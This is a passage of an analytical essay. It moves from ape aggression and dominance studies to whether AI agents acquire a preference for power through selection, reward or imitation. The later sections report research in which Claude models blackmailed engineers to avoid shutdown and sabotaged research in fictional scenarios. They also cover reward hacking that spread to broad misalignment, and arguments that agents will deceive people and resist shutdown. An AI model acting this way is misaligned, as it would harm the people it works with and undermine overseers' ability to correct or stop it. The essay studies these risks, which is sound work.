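The communities probably differ, because differences in how the studies counted incidents cannot explain why adult males fought physically at Kokolopori and not at Wamba. Shibata and Furuichi compared one group of each species, and one of the two Gombe communities had only two males, which left little opportunity for fights among males. With samples this small, a difference between a few groups can easily look like a difference between species. This is a serious concern because the zoo studies found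 large differences between groups.

### Dangerous companions

Mouginot and colleagues use the Hawk–Dove game to explain how chimpanzees could kill more often than bonobos but fight less often. Male chimpanzees form alliances, so a male who starts a fight may soon face several opponents. He also needs the other males to help defend the territory, and fighting them makes that harder. Both raise C, the game's penalty for fighting. Male bonobos mostly compete alone. Two or more males acted together in only 1.0% of attacks by the bonobos that observers followed, compared with 13.2% for the chimpanzees.

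V may differ as well. Winning may be worth more to a male bonobo because fewer males share the benefits. In both species, males who made more physical attacks mated more often, and at Kokolopori, two males with the highest rates of physical aggression fathered 80% of the young sired by males in the study.

If V is 2 for both species, but C is 4 for bonobos and 10 for chimpanzees, half the bonobos and a fifth of the chimpanzees should play Hawk. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured C for either species. The team had no data on how often bonobos wound each other, though museum skeletons show more injuries among chimpanzees. The explanation is plausible because it accounts for two facts that seem to conflict. Alliances among male chimpanzees make it dangerous to fight within the group but safe to attack a lone neighbour.

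The self-domestication hypothesis predicts that male bonobos will be less aggressive than male chimpanzees, both towards females and towards other males. The findings support only the first prediction. Hare told The New York Times (2024) that parts of the hypothesis "clearly need refinement" and that researchers may have to treat different kinds of aggression separately. But he added that chimpanzees "murder, and bonobos don't."

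Wrangham had already distinguished proactive aggression, which is planned and directed at a goal, from reactive aggression, which is a quick response to a threat or frustration. Selection could have reduced planned killing in bonobos without reducing ordinary quarrels. Dogs offer some support for this narrower hypothesis, since they attack other groups in coalitions less than wolves do but are not less aggressive in every way within their own groups. The hypothesis may well be right, but it was meant to explain killing by chimpanzees, so it needs other evidence, such as a difference in how chimpanzees and bonobos respond to a lone stranger.

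### Meetings between bonobo groups

Bonobo groups often feed and groom together when they meet, but their meetings are not always friendly. Glowacki cites a study at Kokolopori in which 15% of meetings led to injuries. At LuiKotale, another site in the Democratic Republic of Congo, researchers saw 19 meetings in three months, and 47% of them included large attacks by coalitions.

Until recently, researchers had no clear case of a bonobo dying from such a meeting. Gareta García and colleagues describe one at Kokolopori in August 2024. Members of two communities, Kokoalongo and Ekalakala, were feeding around a fruiting vine when four Kokoalongo females and one male chased an Ekalakala female named Rose and attacked her on the ground. Fifteen minutes later, observers saw a young Kokoalongo female carrying Rose's 52-day-old daughter, who appeared unhurt. Nobody had seen how the infant became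 separated from her mother.

The young female's adolescent brother later took the infant, dragged her along the ground and dropped her from a tree. Chapman, the siblings' mother and one of Rose's attackers, then carried the infant and moved the infant's head towards her nipples, but she may have had no milk. The infant died the next day with no visible injury that would explain her death, and Chapman carried the body for two more days.

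Gareta García and colleagues interpret the infant's death as a by-product of the attack on Rose. No adult attacked the infant, and Chapman's behaviour looked more like adoption than infanticide. They also stress that this is a single event. It shows that bonobo coalitions can seriously harm outsiders, but not that bonobos kill to weaken their neighbours. The two communities even stayed together for the rest of the day and nested near each other.

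Bonobos rarely kill, possibly because they have few opportunities. They travel in larger and more stable parties than chimpanzees, so they may seldom find a stranger alone, and their males rarely act together. A male bonobo might therefore be as ready to kill as a male chimpanzee but almost never encounter the conditions that would trigger it, or he might lack that readiness. Observers would need to see many meetings between several male bonobos and a lone stranger to find out which is true.

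### How females gain rank

Dominance also varies with circumstances. Male bonobos are larger than females but often give way to them. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combines records from six wild communities, covering 30 community-years and 1,786 conflicts between a male and a female. The male submitted in 61% of conflicts on average. This share ranged from 18% in the Ekalakala community in 2016 to 100% in another community in 1998.

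The team tested three explanations for this variation, and the data did not support two of them. The first is that animals that have lost fights tend to lose again, so in a group with many males, some may lose so often that they fall below females. But females had no more power in communities with a larger proportion of males. The second is that females might gain power when several are fertile at once, because a male cannot guard them all and has to win them over without force.

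The third explanation was that females gain power by attacking males together. Females directed 85% of their coalitions at males, and they had more power where they formed coalitions more often. This association appeared in all four of the team's statistical models but was strong in only one, and the analysis covered just 15 community-years. Causation could also run the other way, if females who already have high rank find it safer to join an attack.

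Females at Kokoalongo formed a coalition about every 11 days, and males there submitted in 98% of conflicts in 2020. At neighbouring Ekalakala, females formed a coalition about every 125 days. The two communities meet regularly in the same forest, so they are unlikely to differ much in climate or inherited disposition. Their membership and social history seem more likely to explain the difference.

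Coalitions of female bonobos can be very dangerous to males. Pashchevskaya, Fruth and colleagues (2025), in *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos*, describe an attack at LuiKotale on a male of the females' own group, during which not even his close maternal relatives helped him. According to Live Science's *A forest with bonobos has never been so quiet*, five females beat and bit him for about half an hour, and he lost several toes and part of an ear. Two days earlier, Pashchevskaya had seen him try to grab the infant of one of the attackers. He disappeared after the attack. She believes he died, but another primatologist pointed out that missing males have sometimes returned after months. Such attacks are rare, and males may avoid them by giving way.

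In wild chimpanzee communities, all adult males outrank all adult females. In *Female Affiliation and Status in Semi-Free-Ranging Chimpanzees*, Bryer, Barnes and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when females no longer have to compete for food. Their subjects were 17 males and 28 females at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, where the chimpanzees roam a forest but keepers provide much of their food. The females receive contraceptives, so few have infants to look after.

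In the wild, males are more sociable than females, but here both sexes groomed and spent time with others about equally. Coalitions accounted for 22.9% of the females' attacks on average and 6.5% of the males'. Nine females, or about 30%, outranked at least one male.

The change in rank was smaller than that figure suggests. Males won 380 fights against females and lost 14, and most of those losses were by the three lowest-ranking males. Chimpanzees acknowledge a superior with a call, the pant-grunt. Females gave it to males 467 times, and no male gave it to a female. Some females outranked males because the scoring method accounts for who beat whom, and those males had lost to many opponents.

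The sanctuary results support the first steps of the food explanation, in which well-fed females spend more time together and cooperate more. The results do not show that food alone would give female chimpanzees the power that female bonobos have. Besides being well fed, the sanctuary chimpanzees differed from wild ones in that most were rescued orphans and few females had young. A comparison group with the same history but less food would have made the effect of feeding clearer.

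### Dominance across primates

Male chimpanzees' power over females is unusual even among primates. *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues, 2025) covers 121 species. One sex counted as strictly dominant if it won more than 90% of contests with the other, or if researchers described it as always dominant. Among the 151 populations with suitable counts, males were strictly dominant in 17%, females in 13%, and neither sex in 70%.

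Lewis, Kirk and Gosselin-Ildari (2023) found in *Evolutionary Patterns of Intersexual Power* that male-biased power was the most common pattern. The two surveys are compatible because males often have the advantage but seldom win almost every contest. For example, a population where males win 80% of contests has a male bias but falls into Huchard's middle group.

Females tend to win more often against males in species that live in trees or in pairs, and where the sexes are similar in size. Males usually dominate when they are more than 50% heavier than females. Huchard and colleagues think part of the reason is that females in trees can escape more easily, which makes it harder for males to control mating. A female who can leave has leverage, in that she controls something a male wants and cannot take by force.

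Dominance can vary greatly within a species. Among patas monkeys, females won between 0% and 61% of contests, depending on the population. But closely related species tend to have similar patterns of dominance, so ancestry matters as well as conditions. Inherited traits such as body size affect what an animal can gain or lose by fighting. For example, a male twice a female's weight risks little by fighting her (a low C), wherever they live.

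### Foragers who restrain their leaders

Human foragers also form coalitions against people who try to dominate them. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that people in egalitarian bands still want to dominate, and some keep trying, but the others unite to restrain them. The group begins with criticism and ridicule, and may go on to ignore the offender's orders, abandon him or, in extreme cases, kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the rest of the group holds power over the people who would otherwise lead it.

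Boehm believed that people inherited tendencies both to seek dominance and to resent it in others. If he is right, the equality of mobile foragers, which shallow rooters often emphasise, depends on people being able to act together against a bully, and dominance should return when they can't. Stored food may help a leader because he can use it to reward supporters.

The sanctions are good evidence that some people try to dominate, since a band where nobody did would not need them. They are weaker evidence that nearly everyone wants to, because a few ambitious men in each generation could be enough to keep the sanctions in use.

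Restraints on leaders may also affect wars between groups. *The evolution of democratic peace in animal societies* (Hunt, Patel and colleagues, 2024) extends the Hawk–Dove game to groups of leaders and followers. Each group plays Hawk or Dove as a whole, but its members need not share the gains (V) and losses (C) equally. The group's stable rate of playing Hawk is V divided by C for whoever controls the decision, leaders or followers.

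In one example, losing a fight costs a group twice what the prize is worth, and three in ten members are leaders. Each leader gets 55 units of the prize for every 45 a follower gets, and the ratio is reversed for the cost. The calculated Hawk rate is about 66% when leaders decide and 44% when followers decide, compared with 50% if everyone shared the prize and cost equally.

Banded mongooses fit the case where leaders gain more from fighting than followers do. Females often lead their groups into fights, are less likely than males to die in them and may gain matings, and fighting between groups is frequent and violent. In the model, shared decisions reduce fighting only in such cases. If leaders take greater risks for no greater reward, giving followers more say makes the group more warlike. An egalitarian band could therefore still choose to raid its neighbours if most members expected to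 benefit, which may help explain why egalitarian foragers sometimes did.

### Scarcity, climate and population

The Hawk–Dove game suggests that people should fight more when what they compete for matters more to them. Allen and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Resource scarcity drives lethal aggression among prehistoric hunter-gatherers in central California*. They used records of thousands of burials from about 1,500 to 230 years ago to compare injuries with how much plant growth each area supported and how politically complex its societies were. Wounds from sharp weapons such as arrows were more common where the land was less productive, and scarcity predicted them better than political complexity did. Neither predicted injuries from blows to the head, which may reflect a different kind of violence.

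In *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years*, McCool, Wilson and colleagues (2025) studied almost 8,000 skeletons from the Central Andes. They trained a machine-learning model to predict which people had no injuries from violence, using estimates of climate, population and political organisation when and where each person lived. They expected more peace where food was abundant, the climate was stable, population was low and states were strong.

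Low population was linked to peace, as expected. On the coast, the estimated chance that a person had no violent injury ranged from about 70% to 83% depending on population density. Inland, some early population growth seems to have favoured peace, but violence increased at high density. States made almost no difference. Abundance did not bring peace either. The most peaceful conditions were often dry, even though more rain would usually have helped crops.

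McCool and colleagues explain this by arguing that climates that were better for food on average were also less predictable. Farmers who had planned for ordinary years could lose a lot in an extreme one. The Andean valleys and highlands also made it hard to move elsewhere, and people had invested heavily in their land. This account is reasonable, but the data support it less directly than the paper's title implies. Inland, average temperature changed the estimated chance of having no injury by about 15 percentage points, while the direct measure of temperature variability changed it by only five. The argument that stability mattered therefore depends partly on treating dry or warm conditions as signs of a stable climate.

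The models were also only moderately accurate. Given one person with violent injuries and one without, they would pick out the injured person a little over two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. Much of the violence must have had other causes, including local politics and quarrels that don't show up in climate records.

The California and Andes studies measured different things, which may explain why their findings about abundance seem to conflict. Allen and colleagues compared richer and poorer places, while McCool and colleagues also followed changes over thousands of years. A poor but predictable valley might be peaceful even if poor areas usually have more violence. Scarcity also has two opposite effects on V. It makes each meal more valuable, but it can leave a territory with too little to be worth seizing. As with the chimpanzee attacks at Taï, only a separate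 measure of V could show which effect should be stronger.

The studies' findings agree more closely on political complexity, which predicted violence poorly in both regions. This is evidence against the view of some shallow rooters that hierarchy is the main cause of war, but not against the view of those who emphasise crowding. It provides little evidence about when war began, because both records come from the last 10,000 years.

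### Variation and disposition

McCool and colleagues begin from the theory that people have an evolved capacity for both peace and violence, rather than being inherently peaceful or inherently violent. Their results fit that theory, but they would also fit the view that war is a by-product of general intelligence. People who could work out when violence would benefit them might fight under much the same conditions as people with an evolved conditional strategy. Glowacki is right that links between war and ecology do not by themselves show whether selection favoured war.

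The speed of change is more informative. Andean regions moved between violent and peaceful periods as local conditions changed. Genes are unlikely to have changed back and forth to match, so most of this variation was probably in behaviour rather than disposition. The same reasoning applies to bonobo communities in which female power changes from year to year. It doesn't apply to the difference between chimpanzees and bonobos, because they separated more than a million years ago, long enough for their dispositions to diverge.

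Behaviour can also persist when its usual benefits shrink, as it did among the Ngamba chimpanzees. Keepers distributed food so that each animal got enough and none could monopolise it, and contraceptives ensured that mating seldom produced young. Males still threatened and attacked others about five times as often as females did. Most of this aggression came during the parts of the day when keepers brought food, and it nearly stopped in the evening observations, when they brought none.

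This pattern looks more like a response to cues than a calculation about food. Food and rivals were present together, as they would be at a fruiting tree, but fighting could gain a male little extra to eat. The test is imperfect because some food came over the fence, and a male might still have snatched another's share. Males also had no way of knowing about the contraceptives, and high rank may have brought them more matings. But an animal that wanted only to be fed, and understood how the keepers worked, would have had much less reason to fight.

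## How evolution and training each produce a preference for power

The male chimpanzees on Ngamba Island kept fighting at feeding time after fighting had become much less useful. An AI agent has no primate ancestors, but it could still seek power out of habit, or for a different reason.

There are several reasons why an agent that maintains a company's computers might keep asking for more access than its work requires. It may have an inherited drive, because developers kept copying earlier versions that were good at gaining access. It may have a reinforced preference, because during training it earned reward more often when it had more access. It may have worked out that access would help with its current task. Or it may be imitating ambitious people or science-fiction machines from the text it learned to predict.

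The difference between these explanations may show only when conditions change, as with an animal guarding a fruit grove. A reinforced preference, like a drive, can persist after it stops being useful, while an imitator's behaviour should depend on which character it is playing. More than one explanation can apply to the same agent, as seems to be the case with apes.

### Reactive and proactive aggression

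Richard Wrangham's distinction between quick, reactive aggression and planned, proactive aggression has a biological basis. Reactive attacks usually involve strong arousal, while proactive ones involve little. Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that both types involve the same parts of the brain but different wiring between them. He also said that breeders can produce rats with a lot of proactive aggression and little reactive aggression. Selection can therefore change one type without changing the other.

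*Two types of aggression in human evolution* describes humans as high in proactive (planned) aggression, like chimpanzees and unlike bonobos, but low in reactive (impulsive) aggression, more like bonobos. The evidence on bonobos is weaker than this suggests. In The Ecologist's *The evolution of human aggression*, Wrangham says it is uncertain whether bonobos have any significant tendency towards proactive aggression. The high rate of fighting among male bonobos at Kokolopori is also hard to reconcile with low reactive aggression, although the observers distinguished only physical attacks from threats, not planned attacks from impulsive ones.

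Chimpanzee border patrols look proactive, but they also show signs of a bodily motive. *Uniting against a common enemy* notes that cortisol, a stress hormone, and oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, both rise when wild chimpanzees patrol. Recordings of strangers' calls also raise cortisol in captive chimpanzees. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that territorial behaviour varies in intensity but is remarkably similar across populations and subspecies. That similarity is what one would expect if much of the behaviour were inherited.

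Bonobos seem to respond differently. *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* found no rise in oxytocin when groups met. The difference could be inherited, but these meetings were mostly tolerant, so the bonobos may have had little to respond to.

An animal can plan an attack and also have a drive to attack. *Honor in the Wild* quotes Wrangham's definition of proactive aggression, which allows the reward to be external or internal. A male chimpanzee who stalks a stranger may want fruit trees or may find the attack itself rewarding, and he would need to be just as careful either way. The most plausible account of a raid is that males inherit some motive for hostility towards strangers and act on it when they outnumber their opponents.

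*Maladaptive Aggression*, an article on impulsive aggression in children, warns that dividing aggression into two types can be too simple. A man who broods over an insult for a week and then lies in wait for his enemy, for example, is both angry and deliberate.

### Natural selection among AI systems

An AI system could acquire something like an inherited drive if natural selection acted on AI systems. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will bring this about. He relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated without mentioning genes:

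1. Variation: individuals differ from one another.
2. Inheritance: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential reproduction: some variants spread more than others.

AI systems seem to meet all three conditions. Companies and armies want different agents for different work. Developers base new models on old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. Customers adopt some systems and abandon others. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers, where Internet Explorer lost its users and Microsoft moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

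Hendrycks also needs the claim that selection will favour selfish systems. His main reason is that agents with weaker restrictions have more options. An agent ordered never to break the law will sometimes lose to one ordered not to get caught breaking it. A company that checks all its agents' decisions may lose to a company that trusts them. Hendrycks expects that, over time, the most successful agents will deceive people, gain influence and resist shutdown. They could also evolve very fast, since many generations of software fit into one human lifetime.

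Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others. An agent can be selfish in this sense without intending to be. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner, but they don't do it in order to spread their genes. An AI that leaves someone without a job can also count as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, includes AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. Many AI systems will probably be selfish by this definition, but so is a spreadsheet program that puts bookkeepers out of work. The definition makes Hendrycks's conclusion easier to reach but less informative about whether machines will have a drive for power.

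### Domesticated and feral machines

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding, which has produced many meek and obedient animals. In their view, what matters is who controls reproduction. Under blind selection nobody does, and whatever survives and reproduces best becomes more common, which nearly always favours looking after oneself. Under guided selection, someone with foresight picks the parents and may prefer the opposite traits. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or at least stopped them from reproducing. AI systems are domesticated in this sense because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw, and GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 competing in the wild and copying itself with slight changes.

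A simple calculation shows why Lewontin's conditions cannot settle the matter. Suppose half the agents on the market are strict about the law and half are lax, and that customers make 1.2 copies of each lax agent for every copy of a strict one. The ratio of lax to strict agents then grows by a factor of 1.2 in each round, and after ten rounds 86% of agents are lax. Now suppose that regulators catch and withdraw 30% of the lax agents in every round. The factor becomes

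1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84,

and after ten rounds only 15% are lax. There is variation, inheritance and differential reproduction in both cases, yet selection works in opposite directions. With these figures, lax agents decline as long as regulators catch more than one in six.

Hendrycks would say that competition tends to weaken such checks. Boudry and Friederich reply with examples of industries that became safer while firms competed. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, which exposed poor security at Pan Am, contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many uses and its workings are obscure. But breeders succeeded for a long time without understanding genetics, despite occasional accidents such as poisonous potatoes. These examples show that competition doesn't always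 erode safety, but they are less helpful for predicting what will happen with AI, because a plane crash is obvious, while an agent's faults may stay hidden.

Boudry and Friederich quote a remark by Darwin that points to this difficulty: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". If lax agents learn to hide what they do and regulators catch only 10% of them, the factor in the calculation rises to 1.08, and lax agents make up 68% of the total after ten rounds. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to Hendrycks. It is less reassuring about a preference for power that began through reward or imitation, because selecting agents by their visible behavior could preserve that preference without having created it.

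Domestication may also reduce only one type of aggression. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham (2019) discusses silver foxes that breeders selected only for tameness. The foxes became docile and developed other traits typical of domestic animals. This docility depends on low reactive aggression, and he says its relation to proactive aggression is unknown. The comparison of dogs with wolves suggests that the two types may sometimes decline together.

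Wrangham reports that humans fight within their own groups hundreds of times less often than chimpanzees or bonobos do. He thinks humans became this docile because language allowed weaker men to conspire to execute domineering ones. If he is right, people became less quick to fight partly through planned killing. An AI developer might similarly remove every sign of hostility from a model's conversations without changing how it behaves in long, planned tasks.

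Boudry and Friederich make an exception for systems that "go feral". If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for money and computing power, blind selection could take over. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous. They also stress that a domesticated system may not be safe, since an army could breed AI for killing as people have bred dogs for fighting. If AI systems designed their own successors, selection would not be blind, because the designers would use foresight. But their goals would still guide the selection, and if they wanted power, their foresight would make the danger worse.

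### Preferences that training reinforces

Reward can create a preference for power within a single agent, without any competition between agents. In one basic form of reinforcement learning, the update after an action is

θ′ = θ + αR ∇log π(a | s).

Here θ and θ′ are the network's parameters before and after the update, π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and α sets the size of the step. The term ∇log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. So if the agent gained access to a server and then earned a reward, the update strengthens whatever made it try to gain access, whether that was a wish to finish the task or a liking for access.

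This ambiguity can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend, because the two goals coincided during training. The agent that collected keys and ignored chests is an example. Suppose that opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, and that training always provides more chests than keys. Every key is then worth one more chest, so an agent that likes keys for their own sake, and opens chests along the way, can earn as much as an agent that cares only about chests. If the designers now provide ten keys and two chests, eight keys are useless, and the difference in motive becomes visible.

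Keys give the agent more options, so they are a small form of power. Money, access and influence might have the same role in more realistic training. But a preference for keys in a simple game is much narrower than a general preference for power. A network trained on many tasks might learn a separate habit for each, or learn to acquire resources only where that had helped. Designers can also break the link between keys and reward by including tasks in which extra keys earn no reward or reduce it.

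Natural selection nearly always favours some form of self-preservation, because an animal that dies before breeding leaves no descendants, however good it was at other things. Training by reward does not necessarily favour it, because a network is not penalised when a task ends and the program stops, unless stopping reduces its reward. Reinforcement could still favour survival in tasks where an agent earns more reward the longer it runs. Designers choose the tasks, so they have more control over whether this happens than anyone has over natural selection.

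### Is evolution a model of training?

Some writers use human evolution as their main example of goal misgeneralization. Selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people now use contraception and pursue careers instead. They argue that training may likewise produce AI agents that want something other than what they were trained to pursue. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* draws the opposite lesson and disputes the common claim that contraception only recently broke the link between sex and offspring.

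Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between evolution and training. He argues mainly against the "sharp left turn", the idea that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead of people's methods for keeping AI under control, but his reasoning also applies to goals. Evolution has an outer level, where selection slightly changes the mix of genes in each generation, and an inner level, where every animal's brain learns throughout its life. At two updates a second, a human brain would make about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Death then erases most of what it learned, except what culture passes on.

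Modern AI training does not have this structure. It directly updates the network that will later do the work, so there is no separate learner that starts from nothing, makes a billion adjustments and then dies. Pope adds that each modern person's brain learned afresh from modern surroundings, rather than being trained by evolution on the savannah and then moved to a city. Contraception therefore shows that different training produces different goals, not that a finished agent's goals go wrong when its situation changes. Pope prefers to draw evidence about AI from how people learn values within a lifetime.

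In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that if people had turned out to consciously maximise their own genetic fitness, everyone would have taken that as a good sign for AI. He concludes that the opposite result must be at least a slightly bad sign. In the comments, Pope maintains that the causes at work in evolution and in AI training are too different for anything useful to carry over.

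Some rough numbers suggest that each of them is partly right. Suppose that, before looking at human history, someone gives AI training a 50% chance of producing the goals its designers intend. Because evolution is such an indirect process, they give it only a 5% chance of producing people who try to maximise their genetic fitness. Had it done so, they would have raised their estimate for AI to 90%. Since it did not, their estimate should fall to

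(0.50 − 0.05 × 0.90)/0.95 ≈ 0.48.

That is a drop of only two percentage points. Mowshowitz is right that human history is evidence, but it is very weak evidence if evolution was as badly suited to producing such people as Pope claims.

Mowshowitz has a better reply: if people's goals depend on what each brain learns from, then an AI system's goals will presumably depend on the details of its data and rewards, which developers will keep changing as they build more capable systems. Pope's conclusion is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. The evolutionary comparison is also unnecessary, because the experiment with keys and chests demonstrates goal misgeneralization without it.

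### Reasoned means and imitation

An agent may also seek power because it has worked out that power would help it reach its goal. The coffee robot does this, though it has no drive for power and was never rewarded for seeking it. In language models, this motive is easy to confuse with imitation. A model that resists shutdown may be reasoning that it cannot finish its work if someone switches it off, or it may be imitating stories in which computers resist shutdown.

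*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4, a family of Anthropic models, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. It concludes that rewards had probably not encouraged this behaviour. Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with little that resembled the scenarios, in which the model acts on its own with software tools. The researchers think that in such unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about how an AI behaves from ordinary text, most likely science fiction.

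One test, a related scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, helps separate imitation from reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Sabotage was just as useful under any name, so reasoning about its usefulness cannot explain the difference. The result does not rule out reasoning altogether, because the model still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. A model might also imitate a character who reasons carefully about how to gain power, in which case both explanations would be true.

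The team then trained models on stories about AIs that behaved well, and misbehaviour declined even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training on a larger set of documents, which combined such stories with texts about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results show that training on text can change how a model behaves in situations the text does not describe. They are weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

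A direct test of the cause has to vary the training text from the start of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. The bad action, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, was always one that would serve many goals.

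| Training text | Bad choices, topics in the synthetic documents | Bad choices, other topics |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on topics the synthetic documents did not cover. The bad examples had a small effect on topics they covered and none on the others. A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time, so 51% could mean that the model had no preference rather than that it had learned to be hostile. After further training on conversations, the model trained on documents about bad AIs even made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Removing discussion of AI helped, which suggests that ordinary web text does make models somewhat worse. But the filter removed nearly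 all discussion of AI, not just stories about hostile machines, and the team could do only one training run for each condition.

The effect of imitating people is harder to assess from this experiment because the filter did not remove histories of kings, wars and office politics. The filtered model still chose the bad action in 22% to 31% of cases. Some of those choices may come from what people have written about people, and some may be guesses.

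Researchers disagree about when such text has the most effect. Tice and colleagues found that most of the benefit remained when they added good examples only near the end of the initial training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found an advantage in starting earlier. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of training documents, in which an AI character judged what it had just read by a set of written principles. Models trained on the comments from the beginning made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Models trained on them only near the end got better at refusing harmful requests but did not improve on the dilemmas. The advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points for a smaller model and 19 for a larger one trained on five times as much text.

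The studies used different material and tests, so both results may be correct. A model may be able to learn late in training what an AI should do in familiar kinds of situation, while more general values take longer. Minder and colleagues' models had at most 3 billion parameters, and it is uncertain whether the trend continues in much larger ones. Their method also worked less well when the later training on conversations didn't match the character in the comments.

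Imitation can change what a model learns from reward. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring to earn reward without doing the task properly. A model that learned to do this became misaligned in other ways too. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it remained misaligned in tasks where it acted on its own. The wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers trained the model on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. Apparently the model had learned from text that cheats are bad characters, so rewarding it for cheating also reinforced the other traits of a bad character. If so, a reward for gaining access might have quite different effects depending on whether the model associates access with thieves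 or with careful administrators.

Good examples are only a partial defence. Tice and colleagues also found that theirs did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after later training on a narrow set of unsafe data.

### Which ape findings bear on which route

The births that followed territorial expansion at Ngogo show how selection could favour an inherited drive in male chimpanzees to attack their neighbours, and the males' hormonal changes on patrol suggest what form that drive takes. The closest parallel in AI would be a population of systems that copy themselves without supervision. Domestic animals are a better comparison for systems whose reproduction people control, though mainly for traits that people can see.

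Evidence that apes adjust to experience within their lifetimes is more relevant to preferences reinforced by training. If the female bonobos at Kokoalongo learned that coalitions work, that learning resembles training by reward more than natural selection does. The Ngamba males' fighting may also be relevant, although nobody knows how much of it they had learned.

The finding that chimpanzees attack when they greatly outnumber a victim could inform predictions about agents that reason about how to achieve their goals. It helps identify when force carries little risk for the attacker, which could matter to any agent that had something to gain from force. But it cannot show that a machine would want what force could bring, or that it would have no scruples about using force.

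We can learn little from apes about how language models imitate text. But a model's training text includes accounts of chimpanzee "wars" alongside histories of human conquest, and the model might draw on either when it plays a ruthless character. To find out, researchers would have to repeat Tice and colleagues' experiment, removing those accounts from the training text instead of the discussion of AI.

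## Whether power is useful for many goals or only in some environments

An agent that reasons about how to reach its goal will seek power only when power would help. Omohundro and Russell argued from examples, such as the coffee robot, that it usually would. Since 2019 researchers have tried to prove it. They fix an environment and work out for how many goals an agent's best strategy is to avoid shutdown or keep its options open. The theorems show that power is useful for a wide range of goals, provided the agent is likely to get it without giving up much. By contrast, biologists who compare apes have evidence from many environments but about very few goals.

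### Power as average achievable value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell used for his robot, with a finite number of states and actions. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward over time. Turner and colleagues fix the states and actions, vary the reward function, and ask what the optimal policies have in common.

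They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s) be the most reward an agent can expect if it starts in state s, with later rewards discounted by γ, and let R(s) be the reward for s itself. The power of s is then

((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)] over possible reward functions.

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot change. The factor in front turns a total into a reward per step, so power doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, it gets 2/3. With k states to choose from, it gets k/(k + 1).

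Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. The formula provides one, in which a position promotes a goal if the agent can expect more reward from there. But it measures what the best possible policy could achieve, even if the agent doesn't know that policy. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery, where some choice of ticket would win but we wouldn't say the buyer has the power to win. They therefore suggest a variant based on the best policy the agent knows. In an example with five end states, an agent that moves at random has a power of 1/2 by this measure, one that knows how to reach three of them has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6.

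### An example with four end states

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one end state, or stay on, which lets it pick any of three others and remain there. The agent does not discount later rewards, so only the reward of the final state matters. If the four rewards are independent and uniform, each state is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4.

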